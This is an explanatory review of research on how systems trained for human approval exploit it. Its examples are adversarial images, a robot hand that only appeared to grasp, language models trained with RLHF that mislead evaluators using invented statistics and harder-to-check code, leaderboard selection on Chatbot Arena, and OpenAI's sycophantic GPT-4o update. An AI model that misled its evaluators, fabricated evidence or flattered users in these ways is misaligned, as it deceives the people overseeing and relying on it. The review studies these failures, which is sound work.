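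### Altered images that networks designed and people judged

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used gradients from ten neural networks to find image changes that made all ten mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They first blurred each network's input much as the human eye blurs the edges of a scene. No colour value changed by more than 32 levels out of 255. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they would generally still call the cat a cat.

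The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two labels. As a control, some images had the alteration applied upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Participants could be tested on more than one of the three category pairs, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. Accuracy was lower with the altered images than with the originals in 69 of the 91 combinations, and lower than with the controls in 61.

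A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), gives effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment. The altered images caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the control, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. When about 50 other people compared cats and dogs without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of altered images, against 8.9% of controls. Some of the extra errors may have occurred because the pattern covered useful parts of the picture.

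Elsayed and colleagues also showed participants pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane that they had to call a cat or a dog. Participants chose the networks' target label more often than chance in all three pairs of categories. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong label over the other.

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes and removed the time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side, for example two omelettes, one altered to look like a cat to a network and the other like a truck. They picked the one that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. On average, participants' choices matched the networks' preference between 53% and 57% of the time.

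In the omelette-type experiment, people chose the expected version 52% of the time with the smallest change, two levels out of 255. A neural network that was not used to design the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is reliable but very weak, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Choosing the expected version also isn't an error in the usual sense, since neither image shows a cat.

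*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) offers another explanation for the results of earlier studies of this type. It reports that people and networks agreed only weakly, and partly because participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With tighter controls, agreement fell almost to chance. This explanation is less convincing for the omelette experiment, because the changes to the images were very small and participants answered differently about the same two pictures depending on the question. A shared sensitivity to faint patterns is probably a better explanation of that result.

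These searches found changes that fool networks without using any human answers, and the researchers then checked whether people were slightly affected too. The networks supplied the direction of the change, as substitute models do in attacks on classifiers. The results show that people have a weakness of this kind, but not that comparisons could find it. Confirming a win rate of 52% takes thousands of comparisons, and finding such a pattern from scratch would be far harder. For images with 196,608 colour values, like the ones used here, the formula for hesitant raters implies that it would take about 8 trillion comparisons to get within 60 degrees of the best change of this size, if that change won only 52% of the time.

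### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought preference comparisons to modern reinforcement learning, and its search used people's answers. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which behaviour was better. The policy trained on a reward model's scores while raters continued to compare new clips.

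Much of what the policies learned was real improvement. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same task, but it produced a clumsier flip. The researchers used 700 comparisons on other simulated robot tasks, at three to five seconds each.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be holding it. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because evaluators approved a grasp that never happened. OpenAI does not say how many comparisons it took.

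The raters may have judged correctly from what they could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes the failure to the single camera angle, from which a hand around the ball and a hand in front of it look the same. If so, more comparisons or more raters would not have helped, because every rater would still have lacked the information needed to tell the two apart. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

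Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped policies from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. New comparisons would not have helped with the robot hand, because raters would have approved the trick again.

The policy could produce a deceptive result without aiming to. Putting a hand in front of an object is probably easier than grasping it, and the policy could not learn from the comparisons that only grasping was wanted.

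### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of exploitation with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after training, using tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each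 comparison between versions used 250 questions or problems.

Only one of the three rewards came from preference comparisons:

- The general reward model for questions learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models.
- The task-specific reward model for questions imitated people's evaluations of an answer together with its argument.
- The reward for programs was a computer check of whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

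| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, pairwise votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, imitated evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. On the question task, evaluators did hardly better than that before training, and worse after the model was trained with imitated evaluations.

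Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. A few gullible evaluators could not account for the result, because the error rate rose for 76% of individual evaluators in the setting with pairwise votes, and for 71% and 90% in the other two. Reduced effort could not explain it either, because people used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead, its answers became more correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward therefore seems responsible, rather than the training method.

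Evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the task's full set of tests, yet it was harder to catch than the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3%.

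Some of this is an improvement, since a consistent argument is better writing than a muddled one and helps the reader when the answer is right. But evaluators had used muddled arguments as a sign of error, and training made the arguments more consistent without removing the errors.

The three-minute time limit also matters, because a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators could check only a few places and had to trust the argument for the rest. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit. As with the robot hand, the evaluators lacked information that would have exposed the trick, although here it was in the text in front of them.

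The policy never received feedback from the 35 evaluators. In the setting with pairwise votes, it trained on scores from a reward model that had learned from other people's votes on other prompts. The result therefore resembles a transfer attack. It suggests that the voters and the evaluators share weaknesses and that changing raters would not have helped much.

The programming result is weaker evidence about comparisons, because a computer supplied every reward. Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because students check programs in much the same way, so a model trained to pass them will naturally get past people who write similar tests. The reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

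The evidence from pairwise votes comes from one task and one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 that is far weaker than current models. A stronger model could argue more persuasively for its mistakes but would also make fewer of them, so the effect could be larger or smaller. Wen and colleagues also changed their set of questions during the study and reweighted the earlier results, which makes the exact figures somewhat less certain.

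The researchers also tried to catch the misleading programs by looking inside the model. A method that had almost perfectly detected bad behaviour deliberately planted in another model did little better than guessing on this one.

### Choosing a model by public vote

Chatbot Arena also lets developers use people's votes to choose between finished models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the result.

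"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies could test many unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Testing many versions and publishing one score is the same as picking the best of n answers, but with whole models.

Part of the gain from such a selection is luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer who published only the higher score would appear to have a better model.

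The luck in the top score grows with the number of entries. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would on average be about 21 points above the true one. On the Arena's chess-style scale, a 21-point lead means winning 53% of the time. Getting a margin of error this small takes roughly 1,000 votes per model, or about 28,000 for all 27, and choosing one of the 27 uses fewer than five bits of information. This luck should fade if the published model keeps collecting votes.

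When the versions really differ, selection can also find one that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The scores don't show whether the winner was more helpful or only suited the voters' taste in style.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The gain is certainly positive, since the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single one. Its size for real companies is unknown because the scores of the private versions are not public.

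Companies can also train on the prompts they receive from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. In a controlled test, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a set of difficult Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. They interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. A milder interpretation is that models get better at the kinds of prompts they practice on, which is useful if real users ask similar things. The model was trained to imitate example answers, so the experiment doesn't test a search by comparisons.

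### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives two reasons why people's approval had misled the company, one in training and one in the decision to launch.

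During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

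A thumbs-up labels a single answer rather than comparing two. It shows that the answer met the user's own standard, which differs from person to person. A user who approves of a flattering answer doesn't see the plainer one the model could have given. The episode is therefore evidence that a model can exploit human approval, but only indirect evidence about pairwise choices. OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used.

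Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Such tests can include side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage patterns, but OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each had. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users seemed to like it.

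OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI suspects that the combination tipped the model towards flattery, so the thumbs ratings alone may not have been enough. Nobody outside the company can test this, because the training data and the separate versions are not public.

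None of OpenAI's tests before the launch measured sycophancy directly. The company has since added such tests and committed to blocking a launch over problems like this, even when users prefer the new model.
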